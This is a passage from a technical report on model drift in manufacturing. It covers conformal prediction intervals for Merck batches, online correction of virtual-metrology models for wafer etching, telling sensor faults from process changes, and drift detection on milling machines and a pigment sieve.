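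Setting batches aside leaves less data for training, which matters when there are only 100 batches. Merck's researchers used a variant called CV+, which splits the data into parts and trains several models, each without one part. Every batch then supplies an error from a model that did not train on it. However, the coverage guarantee is weaker. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved a worst-case coverage of roughly 1 − 2α for a target of 1 − α, or 80% for a target of 90%. For 100 batches in five parts, their formula gives only about 72%. Barber and colleagues expect the method to reach its target in practice, and it did in most of Merck's tests, but the plant has to check this because 90% coverage is not guaranteed.

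### From 1.9% to over 80% of bad batches

In the study, the ordinary predictions were outside the control limits for only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside them. When a 90% interval crossing either limit also counted as a warning, the system detected over 80% of these batches.

The 1.9% is so low partly because a random forest averages the outcomes of similar past batches, which makes its predictions less extreme than the outcomes themselves. Such a model can follow the general trend quite well and still almost never predict a value beyond the limits. Much of the improvement therefore comes from changing the rule for raising a warning rather than the model. A plant could have achieved something similar by warning whenever a prediction came within a fixed distance of a limit, but conformal prediction offers a principled way to choose that distance.

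Gao and colleagues do not report how many good batches the system flagged. This omission is serious because a system that flagged every batch would detect 100% of the bad ones. SEMICON Korea, a chip industry trade show, published an abstract for a talk by co-author Steven Eulig. The abstract mentions "low false positive rates" but gives no figure and describes a broader set of methods.

The system probably raises quite a few false alarms. With frequent retraining, the prediction intervals were about half as wide as the control range. For limits of 94 and 106, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 3, so the system would flag any combination with a prediction below 97 or above 103. If errors are symmetric, a batch whose 90% interval just touches the upper limit has only about a 5% chance of exceeding it, so about 19 in 20 warnings near that threshold would be false.

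Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches are outside the limits and the system catches 40 of them. If it also flags a fifth of the 950 good batches, it raises 230 warnings, of which only 17% are correct. That may be acceptable here, since the warning comes before production and the planner can choose different lots. False warnings become a problem if the system flags nearly every possible combination of the lots in stock.

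### Coverage is weakest where it matters most

Merck's researchers also sorted the batches by their actual outcome into 20 equal groups. Coverage exceeded 90% in the middle of the range but fell below that level near the control limits, especially the upper one. The model's errors were also largest there. The researchers think the main cause is that the model's inputs omit something that affects extreme batches.

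Better inputs would help, but no model can remove the pattern entirely. Batches with extreme outcomes are disproportionately likely to have had unusually large random deviations, and intervals are likely to miss those batches. Overall coverage can hide this completely. If intervals covered 95% of 950 good batches and none of 50 bad ones, overall coverage would still be about 90%.

The coverage results don't support Gao and colleagues' argument that the intervals are especially reliable for the combinations the system recommends. The system recommends combinations with a predicted value near the centre of the range, but the high coverage was measured for batches whose actual value was near the centre. A batch with a central prediction and a terrible outcome counts towards the poor coverage at the edge. To test their claim, they would have to group the batches by predicted value.

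### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The nine-in-ten argument holds only if the next batch's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. This requires the batches to be exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have occurred in is equally probable. If the supplier's move makes errors larger, a new error is more likely to be the largest of the ten. For example, if errors follow a normal distribution and double in size, an interval that used to have 90% coverage will contain only about 59% of outcomes.

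Merck's process was clearly not exchangeable over the five years, as both the plots of raw materials and the number of bad batches indicate. A detection rate of 1.9% requires at least 52 batches outside the limits, whereas a stable process with normally distributed values would produce about three in 1,200. In the benchmark, coverage was lowest without retraining and approached 90% only at the shortest retraining intervals, so it depended on frequent retraining rather than on the guarantee.

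The researchers suggest tracking coverage over recent batches as a health check. About 10 of the last 100 outcomes should fall outside a 90% interval, usually give or take about 3 by chance. If 20 fall outside, something has almost certainly changed. The check is easy to explain to an operator, but 100 batches take about half a year to accumulate, so catching a sudden change quickly would require a shorter window.

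Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much coverage drift can cost. They give each past batch i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the data would change if batch i and the new batch swapped places, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the batches are independent and the error distributions before and after a change differ by δ on the same scale, d_i is at most 2δ − δ².

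Suppose there are 100 past batches, 80 from before a supplier's move and 20 from after it, with δ = 0.3. Then d_i is at most 0.51 for the old batches and 0 for the new ones. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 40 percentage points, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only about 50% coverage. If each batch instead has 5% less weight than the one after it, the possible loss falls to 17 points and the guaranteed coverage rises to about 73%. These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much better. However, this weighting makes the interval less stable because it depends mainly on the most recent batches.

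A sliding window is a crude version of this method that gives recent batches a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. In Barber and colleagues' experiment on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the coverage of their weighted version stayed close to 90%.

### Intervals that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, needs no assumption about how the data change. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit:

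α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

The target miss rate is α, and α_t is the rate the method uses to calculate interval t. err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The step size γ determines how much α_t changes after each outcome. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

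Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T predictions must end up close to the target:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

In tests on stock prices, a γ of 0.005 worked well, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But chemical batches accumulate slowly. With the same γ and a starting α₁ of 0.1, the miss rate is guaranteed only to be within 181/T of its target after T batches. For Merck's 1,200 batches, that is 15 percentage points, so the miss rate could be as high as about 25%. Narrowing the deviation to 5 points would take about 3,600 batches, or 15 years of production.

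A larger step gives a tighter guarantee but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.05, the deviation after 1,200 batches is at most 1.6 points, but three misses in a row would lower α_t from 0.1 to below zero, and the method would then make the interval infinitely wide. Such an interval always contains the outcome, which raises average coverage, but it would flag every combination of lots for about the next seven batches. High coverage alone doesn't show that the intervals are useful.

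Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. A method can match ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor, and still control its long-run miss rate on any data, but only if its limit on deviation from the target rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of predictions. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step enforces a limit that shrinks like 1/T, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even on stable data. The paper proposes using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the deviation would otherwise exceed the limit. This seems a better fit than constant adjustment for a plant that is stable most of the time.

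Late laboratory results slow the adjustment further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of five steps splits the method into five interleaved sequences, each learning from only every fifth outcome. The harm depends on how long the conditions behind the errors last. A delay of five batches may matter little if a worn part affects hundreds of batches, but it may matter a great deal if each lot of raw material lasts for only ten.

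Newer methods are designed to recover faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift, so the user need not know it in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports simulations in which its method kept coverage near 90% after a sudden change, while other methods did worse. In one setting, its intervals averaged 2.9 units wide, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 for the alternatives. But it measured local coverage over 250 predictions at a time, which is about a year of production at Merck's plant, so the average could hide a few weeks of poor coverage.

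None of these adaptive methods can correct the interval for the first batch from a new site, because they need outcomes to learn from. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, tried to adapt intervals for air pollution using only sensor readings and weather data from the new period. When the intervals were carried from spring to autumn, or from one year to the next, coverage fell well short of the target. Merck's plant tests raw materials before using them, and the new site's lots looked clearly different, so it had a warning available. Until the plant has measured a few batches made from such lots, it would do better to rely on its chemists or a small trial batch than on the width of an interval calculated from the old material.

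## Estimating wafer measurements when sensors and tools change

Chip plants measure only a small share of their wafers, the thin silicon discs on which they build chips. *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012) uses six months of data from an etch chamber, which removes material from wafers with electrically charged gas. The plant measured 793 of the 18,513 wafers in the data, or about one in 23. Etching a wafer took about five minutes, but its measurement arrived several hours later. With a three-hour delay, the chamber could process another 36 wafers before anyone noticed a fault.

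Measuring more wafers would require more instruments and slow production. In *Virtual Metrology White Paper*, Orji, Obeng and colleagues (2018) name lower equipment spending and shorter production times as the main benefits of predicting measurements instead. Measuring can also damage wafers, according to *Improving Virtual Metrology Predictions via Parameter-Based Transfer Learning and Active Learning*, which uses data from a Seagate plant.

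Predictions must stay accurate even though the tool changes often. In the study by Lynn and co-workers, technicians serviced the etch chamber about every ten days. The chamber's sensor data formed four distinct clusters with different average etch rates, and it shifted between clusters only when the chamber was serviced. The best model was retrained on a sliding window of the last 70 measured wafers and was off by 1.15% on average. Because only one wafer in 23 was measured, that window covers about 16 days, so it nearly always mixes data from before and after a service.

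Introducing a new product can harm a model's estimates as much as servicing a tool. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) cites an etching line that introduced a new product with an unchanged recipe. Processing time was previously only weakly related to etch depth, but the two were closely related for the new product. The existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34.

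### A fixed model with small corrections

*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study by two Korean universities and Samsung. The researchers kept the main model fixed and adjusted small corrections to it after every measurement. They used two datasets from etching, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. The model predicted a critical dimension, the size of a tiny structure on the wafer, which the plant measures with light. The inputs came from the tool's sensors and from the light the plasma emits. These signals have different sampling rates and long gaps.

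Some sensor readings rose gradually over time, and the measured dimensions shifted towards larger values from month to month. Choi and colleagues call these changes covariate shift and label shift. Their plots show that the distributions of the inputs and outcomes, p(x) and p(y), changed, but not whether the relation between x and y did.

Their system, GRAPE, adds up three terms:

prediction = fixed base model + feature correction + chamber correction

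The base model summarises each wafer's signals in features such as averages, rise times and dominant frequencies. It keeps the features that correlate most strongly with the measured dimension and combines them by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Its parameters stay fixed after training.

The feature correction uses the features that correlate most with the base model's errors in training. Its weights w start at zero. After each measurement, it compares the measured value with the prediction and adjusts them:

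new w = w + η × error × z / (‖z‖² + λ)

Here z is the list of feature values, ‖z‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by ‖z‖² makes the step size predictable. With η = 0.1, the new weights would have reduced the error on the wafer just measured by about a tenth.

The chamber correction keeps running averages of the remaining errors at four levels: all wafers, each machine, each chamber, and each combination of machine and chamber. Each average μ changes slightly with every measurement:

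new μ = (1 − α) μ + α × remaining error

The correction is a weighted mean of the four averages, with more weight on levels that have more measurements. Suppose that after a service, one chamber's wafers come out 2 nanometres larger than the model predicts. With α = 0.1, the chamber's average is 0.2 after one measurement, passes 1 after seven and reaches 1.8 after 22. This is slow after a sudden jump, so GRAPE has an extra term with a step of 0.5 that reacts only when the shift exceeds a threshold.

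### How much the corrections helped

Choi and co-workers ordered the wafers chronologically and used the first 25% for training, the next 5% for choosing settings and the next 10% for an ordinary test. They kept the last 60% for a blind test and did not use it to choose settings. They compared GRAPE with four fixed models and three that keep learning. The table gives root mean squared errors for some of these models, a measure that counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

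| Method | Dataset 1, test | Dataset 1, blind test | Dataset 2, test | Dataset 2, blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
| Fixed transformer | 0.182 | 1.302 | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Linear model refitted on a sliding window | 0.195 | 0.728 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| Linear model updated after each wafer | 0.165 | 0.988 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| AdaOTP (a changing mix of several predictors) | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0.784 | 0.815 |
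| GRAPE | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |
| GRAPE without the chamber correction | 0.172 | 1.233 | 1.099 | 1.131 |

In the first dataset, the measured dimension jumped during the blind test, but the fixed models' predictions stayed near the old level. Their errors became about seven times as large, which could not be predicted from the ordinary test. GRAPE's error rose by only about a quarter.

The last row shows that GRAPE without the chamber correction did about as badly as the fixed linear model, so nearly all of this robustness comes from that correction, which is little more than a set of running averages. Choi and colleagues did not test GRAPE without the feature correction, so it is unclear whether that part is needed. They also did not test the simplest alternative, predicting that the next wafer will measure the same as the last few from its chamber, which might do quite well after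 a lasting jump.

The study also reports R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. On the first dataset, GRAPE's R² rose from 0.19 in the ordinary test to 0.96 in the blind test, even though its errors grew. These results imply that the measured values varied more than five times as much in the blind test, mostly because of the jump, so any model that followed the jump would get a high R². On the second dataset, GRAPE's R² in the blind test was 0.21. Its typical error was 11% smaller than it would have been if it had always predicted the period's average, which can't be calculated until the period ends.

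The results on the first dataset also seem fragile. Replacing the linear base model with a small neural network raised the blind-test error from 0.21 to 0.73, and changing the feature correction's update rule raised it to 0.77. These large effects are odd, because the chamber correction accounts for most of the error reduction. One possible reason is that the settings came from only about 45 wafers, all from before the jump, so how quickly each version reacted to the jump may have been partly luck.

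### Computing is cheap, but measurements are not

Small corrections like GRAPE's are useful more because engineers can interpret them than because they save computation. If one chamber's correction suddenly grows, engineers can inspect that chamber. GRAPE never retrains its base model, and its computation per wafer grows only in proportion to the number of features, though Choi and colleagues give this as a formula and report no running times. But retraining was already fast in 2012, when Lynn and colleagues could retrain their best model on 70 wafers in 26 seconds and a simpler one in 0.03 seconds, while the chamber took five minutes per wafer.

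The main constraint is how often and how soon wafers are measured. The study's datasets include measurements for every wafer, and it assumes that each measurement arrives right after the prediction. In the earlier example, the chamber's average took seven measurements to make up half of a 2-nanometre jump. If the plant measures one wafer in 23, the chamber will process about 160 wafers over those seven measurements, not counting those processed during the measurement delay of several hours.

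A plant may be able to follow drift with fewer measurements by choosing which wafers to measure. In *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this on a public wafer-polishing dataset, using the model's uncertainty to guide the choice. Lynn and co-workers advise measuring more often when a chamber enters a state for the first time. Both approaches depend on the sensors detecting the change.

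Li and colleagues avoid retraining in another way, by using TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on artificial tables of data. They give it the signals and measurements of earlier wafers as examples each time it makes a prediction, and engineers can adapt it by replacing those examples. TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest average error of nine models in all six production conditions, although on etching it was practically tied with XGBoost (13.36 against 13.39). They did not test it in chronological order, which is a serious gap given what happened to the fixed models in the blind test, and they acknowledge that its accuracy on later wafers may be worse.

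### When the sensor changes and the wafer does not

GRAPE's chamber correction removes any lasting error, whatever caused it. That is convenient, but the right response depends on the cause.

Suppose a model predicts a wafer's film thickness from the chamber temperature T as 50 + 0.8T. At 100 degrees, it correctly predicts 130. A technician then recalibrates the sensor, which now reads 2 degrees higher at the same temperature. The model receives 102 and predicts 131.6, although the thickness is still 130. If the chamber had actually become 2 degrees hotter, the model would have received the same reading, and 131.6 would have been correct.

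| Situation | True temperature | Reading | Prediction | True thickness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Sensor reads 2 degrees higher | 100 | 102 | 131.6 | 130 | +1.6 |
| Chamber is 2 degrees hotter | 102 | 102 | 131.6 | 131.6 | 0 |
| Sensor reads higher, model retrained | 100 | 102 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Sensor back to its old scale, retrained model still in use | 100 | 100 | 128.4 | 130 | −1.6 |

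The right repair for the sensor is to subtract 2 from its readings before they reach the model, which puts them on the same scale as the old records. This works from the first wafer and needs no thickness measurements. It also corrects the input to every other model and alarm that uses the sensor. If the new calibration is the accurate one, the plant can instead add 2 to the old records and retrain the model once on them.

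Retraining on the new readings alone would change the model to 48.4 + 0.8T. While the sensor reads high, this gives exactly the same predictions as correcting the input. Once somebody repairs or replaces the sensor, the retrained model is wrong by 1.6 in the other direction. Until then, the model's errors look normal, so nobody has a reason to inspect the sensor. If the sensor keeps drifting, each retraining hides a little more of the fault. Many process plants run this risk, since *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes shifting a soft sensor's output towards the latest laboratory values as a popular way to keep it accurate.

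The fault is even harder to detect if the heater's controller also uses the sensor. The controller lowers the true temperature to 98 degrees so that the reading stays at 100. The model still predicts 130, but the film is only 128.4 thick. No check on this sensor's readings can reveal the problem, because they have not changed. Retraining would make the predictions correct again but leave the chamber 2 degrees too cold.

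Correcting a faulty signal can prevent most of the error it would cause. In one test in *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024), a faulty proximity sensor raised an existing system's error by 869%. When software detected the fault and reconstructed the signal, the error rose by only 7%.

Methods that learn to compensate for drift from the data alone have worked less well. In *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, Zheng and Paiva (2021), working at ExxonMobil, tested several published methods on a public gas-sensor dataset and found that performance still fell substantially. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) reports that several existing methods fail when the validation procedure changes slightly.

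### Telling a sensor fault from a process change

A single sensor often cannot provide the answer. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes a reading as the sum of three parts:

reading = true value + sensor bias + noise

The readings have the same distribution whether the true value or the bias rises by 2, so no test on these readings alone can distinguish the two better than chance. The same is true of a slow drift if the process could have drifted at that speed.

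Klymenko addresses this problem by using other information, such as physical limits or a second sensor. For example, if a chamber can warm by at most 0.1 degrees per second and the reading jumps by 2 degrees in one second, the sensor or the data feed is at fault. In simulations of a water tank and a heated vessel, Klymenko's software attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the sensor. With a second instrument that measured how fast the true value was changing, it correctly attributed 198 of 213. The simulations assume that sensor faults never affect the second instrument, which is optimistic for two sensors that share a power supply or a calibration procedure. When two ordinary thermometers disagree, a plant also needs a third thermometer or a reference to tell which one is wrong.

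| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate of change | Impossible values, jumps too fast for the process | Small errors and slow drift |
| Units and data format | Watts logged as kilowatts, swapped or renamed columns | A wrong value in the right unit |
| Counts of missing and repeated values | Lost connections, frozen sensors | Plausible but wrong values |
| Redundant sensors | Drift in one of them | Faults they share |
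| Reference parts | An instrument that no longer gives the known value | Changes since the last check |
| Maintenance log | When somebody changed something, and what | Unrecorded work |

The first three checks take little enough computation to run on every wafer. *Stream DaQ* (2025) offers them as ready-made tests for live data, including one for frozen sensors. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) describes limits on levels and rates of change for water tanks. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) let a failed check stop the whole pipeline. In a chip plant, it may be better to stop only the predictions and measure the affected wafers, so that one broken sensor does not stop production.

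The measured values need checking too, because a model trained on measurements from a drifting instrument would learn the instrument's errors. *Automatic data quality evaluation for the AVM system* (Huang and Cheng, 2011) presents one quality index for the sensor data and another for the measurements, both designed to keep abnormal data out of training.

A reference part is an object whose true value the plant already knows, such as a wafer with a certified film thickness. If the instrument gives a different value, the instrument has changed. Reference gases serve the same purpose for gas sensors, and *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) proposes exposing the sensors to them again from time to time. Such checks take time, so *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) predicts how each sensor will drift and schedules its next calibration according to how uncertain that prediction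 is. The method was designed for networks of sensors and tested on dissolved oxygen sensors.

Maintenance logs can help engineers find causes that sensor data alone can't identify. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), the gap between measured and predicted motor temperatures moved from around zero to around −7. A sensor fault could have caused this, but the cause turned out to be maintenance work that had changed the cooling. The sensors were still accurate, so the outdated model needed to change.

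Zong and colleagues tried to automate this kind of reading. A language model reads shift logs and maintenance records and classifies the cause of an error as a sensor offset, a change of scale, a different load or a changed process. The system then corrects the output of a frozen soft sensor within set bounds, or keeps the original output if the records are unclear. In tests on mineral processing and a penicillin fermentation benchmark, it cut the average error by more than 20% under the larger changes. The correction doesn't fix a faulty sensor, so the plant should also send the diagnosis to a technician.

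Automatic diagnosis is not ready to run unsupervised. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the software detected 81% of them and named the right cause for 85% of those. It also raised 3.6 false alarms per hour for each signal. At that rate, it would raise more than 4,500 false alarms a day on an etch tool with 53 sensors, like the one in Li and colleagues' data.

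### Estimating what a repair is worth

A plant with several known data problems has to decide which to repair first, often before new measurements arrive. Leest and colleagues, whose test of importance weighting appeared earlier, developed a method for this in October 2026. It recreates today's conditions on old data with known outcomes:

1. Take a reference set of labelled records from a period when the data were sound.
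2. Damage these records in the same way as today's data, for example by deleting the same share of values or applying the same wrong unit.
3. Weight the records so that their mix matches today's, using only variables that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the damaged records and score it against the known outcomes. This estimates its current performance.
5. Undo one fault, leave the others in place and score the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

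For the temperature sensor, the method would add 2 degrees to the readings from old wafers and rerun the model. The numbers below are invented average errors for two products.

| | Product A | Product B | Old mix (50/50) | Today's mix (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sound | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Sensor reads 2 degrees high | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.95 | 3.7 |
| Gain from the repair | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

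The model's error has risen from 2.5 to 3.7, but correcting the sensor would remove only 0.3 of that increase. The other 0.9 comes from making more of product B, which the model predicts badly. Testing the repair on the old product mix would overestimate the gain at 0.45.

Leest and co-workers tested the method on public datasets, including customer, taxi and loan records, after adding faults such as missing fields, stale data and changed scales. For the customer model with missing data, accuracy estimates that assumed nothing had changed were off by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 3.0 for the full method. The full method was not always best, and for one measure on the loan data, assuming no change did better. Weighting improved estimates of the gain from a repair for every dataset, type of fault and measure.

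They also followed the customer model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults and a 37-day delay in receiving labels. In week 6, a failed link between two tables affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, correcting a currency unit was by far the most valuable repair. The full method identified it, whereas the version without weighting estimated that it would do slight harm. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons unrelated to the faults.

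A factory could meet some of the method's assumptions quite easily. Measured wafers from a good period can serve as the reference set if the factory has kept their raw signals. Product, recipe and chamber are usually on record and don't depend on a faulty sensor, so they can be used for weighting. The factory can also recreate a fault if it knows exactly what happened, as with a wrong unit, a lost signal or a recalibration with a recorded offset.

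Unnoticed slow sensor drift is harder to handle, because plant staff cannot recreate a fault they don't know about. In Leest and colleagues' tests with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more faults were left unidentified. The reference set must also contain every product in the current mix, so the method doesn't work when the mix includes a new product.

The method assumes that wafers of the same product, recipe and chamber still behave as they did in the reference period. This is the assumption a chip plant is least likely to meet, because wear and maintenance change how wafers behave, as the four clusters in Lynn and colleagues' chamber illustrate. The plant can check the assumption by measuring a few extra wafers after each service. If the method estimates an average error of 3.7 but the new wafers show an error of 8, the known data faults and the product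 mix don't explain the difference, and the engineers should look for an unknown fault or a change in the chamber.

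## Monitoring machines that age and batches that vary

When an etch chamber wears, a model that predicts wafer dimensions should adapt to the change, whereas a model that monitors the chamber for wear should report it. Harmless drift and a developing fault can look the same in sensor data. Jourdan's 2024 dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt describes one case in which statistical tests found the change and another in which no such test could have worked.

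### A milling machine eighteen months later

In the summer of 2020, researchers in an earlier project at the university milled 392 pockets into eight steel plates. The milling machine's own controller supplied 23 signals, such as the position, current and torque of each axis, 500 times a second. A measuring machine then checked each pocket. The researchers had deliberately disturbed the process, and in 22% of the pockets the feature of interest was out of tolerance.

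Jourdan condensed the signals into 368 features, kept the ten that correlated most strongly with quality and trained eight models. Five were classifiers that learned from good and bad pockets, and three were anomaly detectors that learned only from good ones. In the winter of 2022, the same machine milled another 196 pockets with the same design and disturbances.

| Model | Accuracy, summer 2020 | Accuracy, winter 2022 |
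|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Three anomaly detectors | 0.76–0.94 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Calling every pocket good | about 0.78 | about 0.79 |

By 2022, all eight models did worse than labeling every pocket good would have. Their accuracy and F1 scores imply that the random forest caught about a third of the bad pockets and that two in three of its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors must have flagged roughly 85–95% of the good pockets.

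Jourdan attributes the drift to wear, ageing, the change of season and other small changes that added up. Nobody separated these causes, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from worn machine parts. It was also a laboratory test, and no plant acted on the predictions.

### Finding the change without measuring a part

The drift detectors in this case compare recent data with reference data from 2020 and need no labels. They use two-sample tests, which calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. If that probability is at or below a chosen level α, the detector raises an alarm. Some detectors compare the model's inputs, and others compare its confidence or anomaly scores. The table gives F1 scores for distinguishing 2022 data from 2020 data.

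| What the detector compares | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten features, one at a time | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| The ten features together | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The random forest's confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The decision tree's confidence | 0 | 0 |
| The scores of the three anomaly detectors | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

The anomaly detectors were useless for judging pockets in 2022 but excellent at detecting that something had changed. A single decision tree's confidence never led to a correct alarm, so operators can't assume that any model's confidence will work for detecting changes.

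These scores are probably higher than a working plant would get. The project had introduced its disturbances one after another, so Jourdan had to shuffle the pockets to get a fair mix of training and test data. In production, consecutive parts resemble each other.

In another of Jourdan's experiments, models on a small milling machine had to tell sharp tools from worn ones by their vibration. A drift detector compared the last 50 ten-second windows, about eight minutes of milling, with reference data. Those minutes may contain only one state of wear, while the reference data contain both. Plain two-sample tests on the features therefore flagged almost everything, even when nothing had changed. Their F1 was 0.67. When half the cases are real drift, a detector that always raises an alarm gets the same score.

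The remedy was to compare each recent window only with the nearest reference window whose label matched the model's prediction. This raised F1 to between 0.88 and 0.92 for the three harmful changes. One of these, a 10% faster feed, cut the models' average accuracy from 99% to 54%, barely better than guessing. A slightly crooked workpiece lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, and the detector mostly raised no alarm for it.

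This works because the reference data include worn tools. New data from a worn tool therefore have similar neighbours, and the detector does not flag them as drift. A plant that has recorded only healthy operation lacks such neighbours in its reference data.

### A pigment sieve that differs from batch to batch

A chemical company that makes pigments for cosmetics, food and cars uses a metal mesh to sieve out coarse particles at the end of its process. The mesh occasionally tears and lets these particles into the product. Workers check it through a window every two hours, but dust often hides the tear. Laboratory tests of samples are accurate but take hours to days. If the mesh has torn, the company has to reprocess or discard whatever it sieved in the meantime.

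An ultrasonic device shakes the sieve's mesh about 35,000 times a second. Jourdan attached two accelerometers to the outside of a test sieve and sampled the vibration 102,400 times a second, since the sampling rate must be at least twice the vibration's frequency. In each of four trials, the sieve ran for a while before someone tore the mesh with a sharp object.

The tear visibly changed the vibration within a trial, but the trials also differed strongly from each other, before and after the tear, because the mesh size and mounting position varied. A single model for all trials would not have worked, so Jourdan trained a new one for each trial on its first 20%, when the mesh was intact. The best model was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal signals and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. It scored two-second segments of the recordings, with an average ROC-AUC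 of 0.91.

In late 2023, the company installed the system on two production sieves. It works as follows:

1. The plant's production software signals that a new production run has started.
2. The system records the vibration for two hours, on the assumption that the mesh is intact.
3. It trains a new autoencoder on these recordings.
4. For the rest of the run, which can last days or weeks, it sends anomaly scores to the operators' screens.

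Two tears had occurred on these sieves by the time of the dissertation, and a later check confirmed that the model had detected both. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that detects only a third of tears would still have a one-in-nine chance of detecting both. Jourdan gives no count of false alarms. A sieve produces 43,200 two-second segments a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per segment would mean about 43 false alarms a day unless the system waits for several high scores in a row. The company kept its manual inspections while it assessed the system.

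### When to test for drift and when to retrain on a trigger

Jourdan calls the milling approach active, because it keeps testing the data for changes. The pigment approach is passive. It retrains after a set time or a known event, whether or not anything has changed. (Some authors use "passive" for models that learn from every new item.) The choice depends mainly on how long faults last and on what the plant knows:

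| Situation | Approach |
|---|---|
| True outcomes keep arriving | Count the model's errors |
| Faults are brief, or the model has learned from labelled examples of them | Active |
| Faults persist once they begin, and the model knows only healthy operation | Passive |
| The causes of drift are few, well known and available as signals | Passive, or both together |

The dissertation generally favors active detection, alone or combined with a passive trigger, because a purely passive system retrains when nothing has changed and misses a sensor that breaks between triggers. Active detection suits milling because a bad pocket is brief. A torn mesh, however, is a lasting fault, and a test that detects only a lasting change in vibration cannot distinguish it from a slipped sensor.

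Passive retraining does not answer that question. If the mesh tears during the first two hours, the new model learns the torn mesh as normal and may raise no alarm for the whole run. Two hours are less than 2% of a five-day run, so this should be rare if tears occur at random. It would be more common if new meshes tend to tear soon after installation, or if a mesh torn in the previous run went unnoticed and stayed in use.

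### How a model learns to accept a fault

Slow wear is harder to handle than a sudden tear because it affects the data from every retraining period. Suppose a bearing's vibration rises by 2% a week, and the monitoring system raises an alarm at 10% above normal. If the system resets "normal" every week to the previous week's level, it only ever measures a 2% rise and never raises an alarm, although the vibration doubles in 35 weeks. It would have raised an alarm in week five if it had kept the original level as normal.

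A model can start treating a fault as normal in this way even if its parameters never change. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on time series from many fields, on 51 signals from a water treatment plant. TimesFM predicts the next values from the latest 100, and a large error is supposed to indicate a fault. The error jumped when a fault began and again when it ended. In between, it fell to almost zero, because all 100 input values were by then faulty and the model could predict the next faulty values well from them. The method's F1 score for marking faulty periods was close to zero.

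Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal features to a separate anomaly detector trained on normal operation. It reached an F1 of 0.48, whereas a simple principal component analysis, fitted once to seven days of normal operation, had scored 0.83 in earlier work. They tested only one pretrained model on one plant's data, and they cite another study in which features from a different pretrained model did well. But their explanation of the forecasting failure applies to any system that compares new data only with recent data. Such a system can still be useful for marking when a change occurs, if someone investigates before the error drops again.

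### Fewer false alarms in injection moulding

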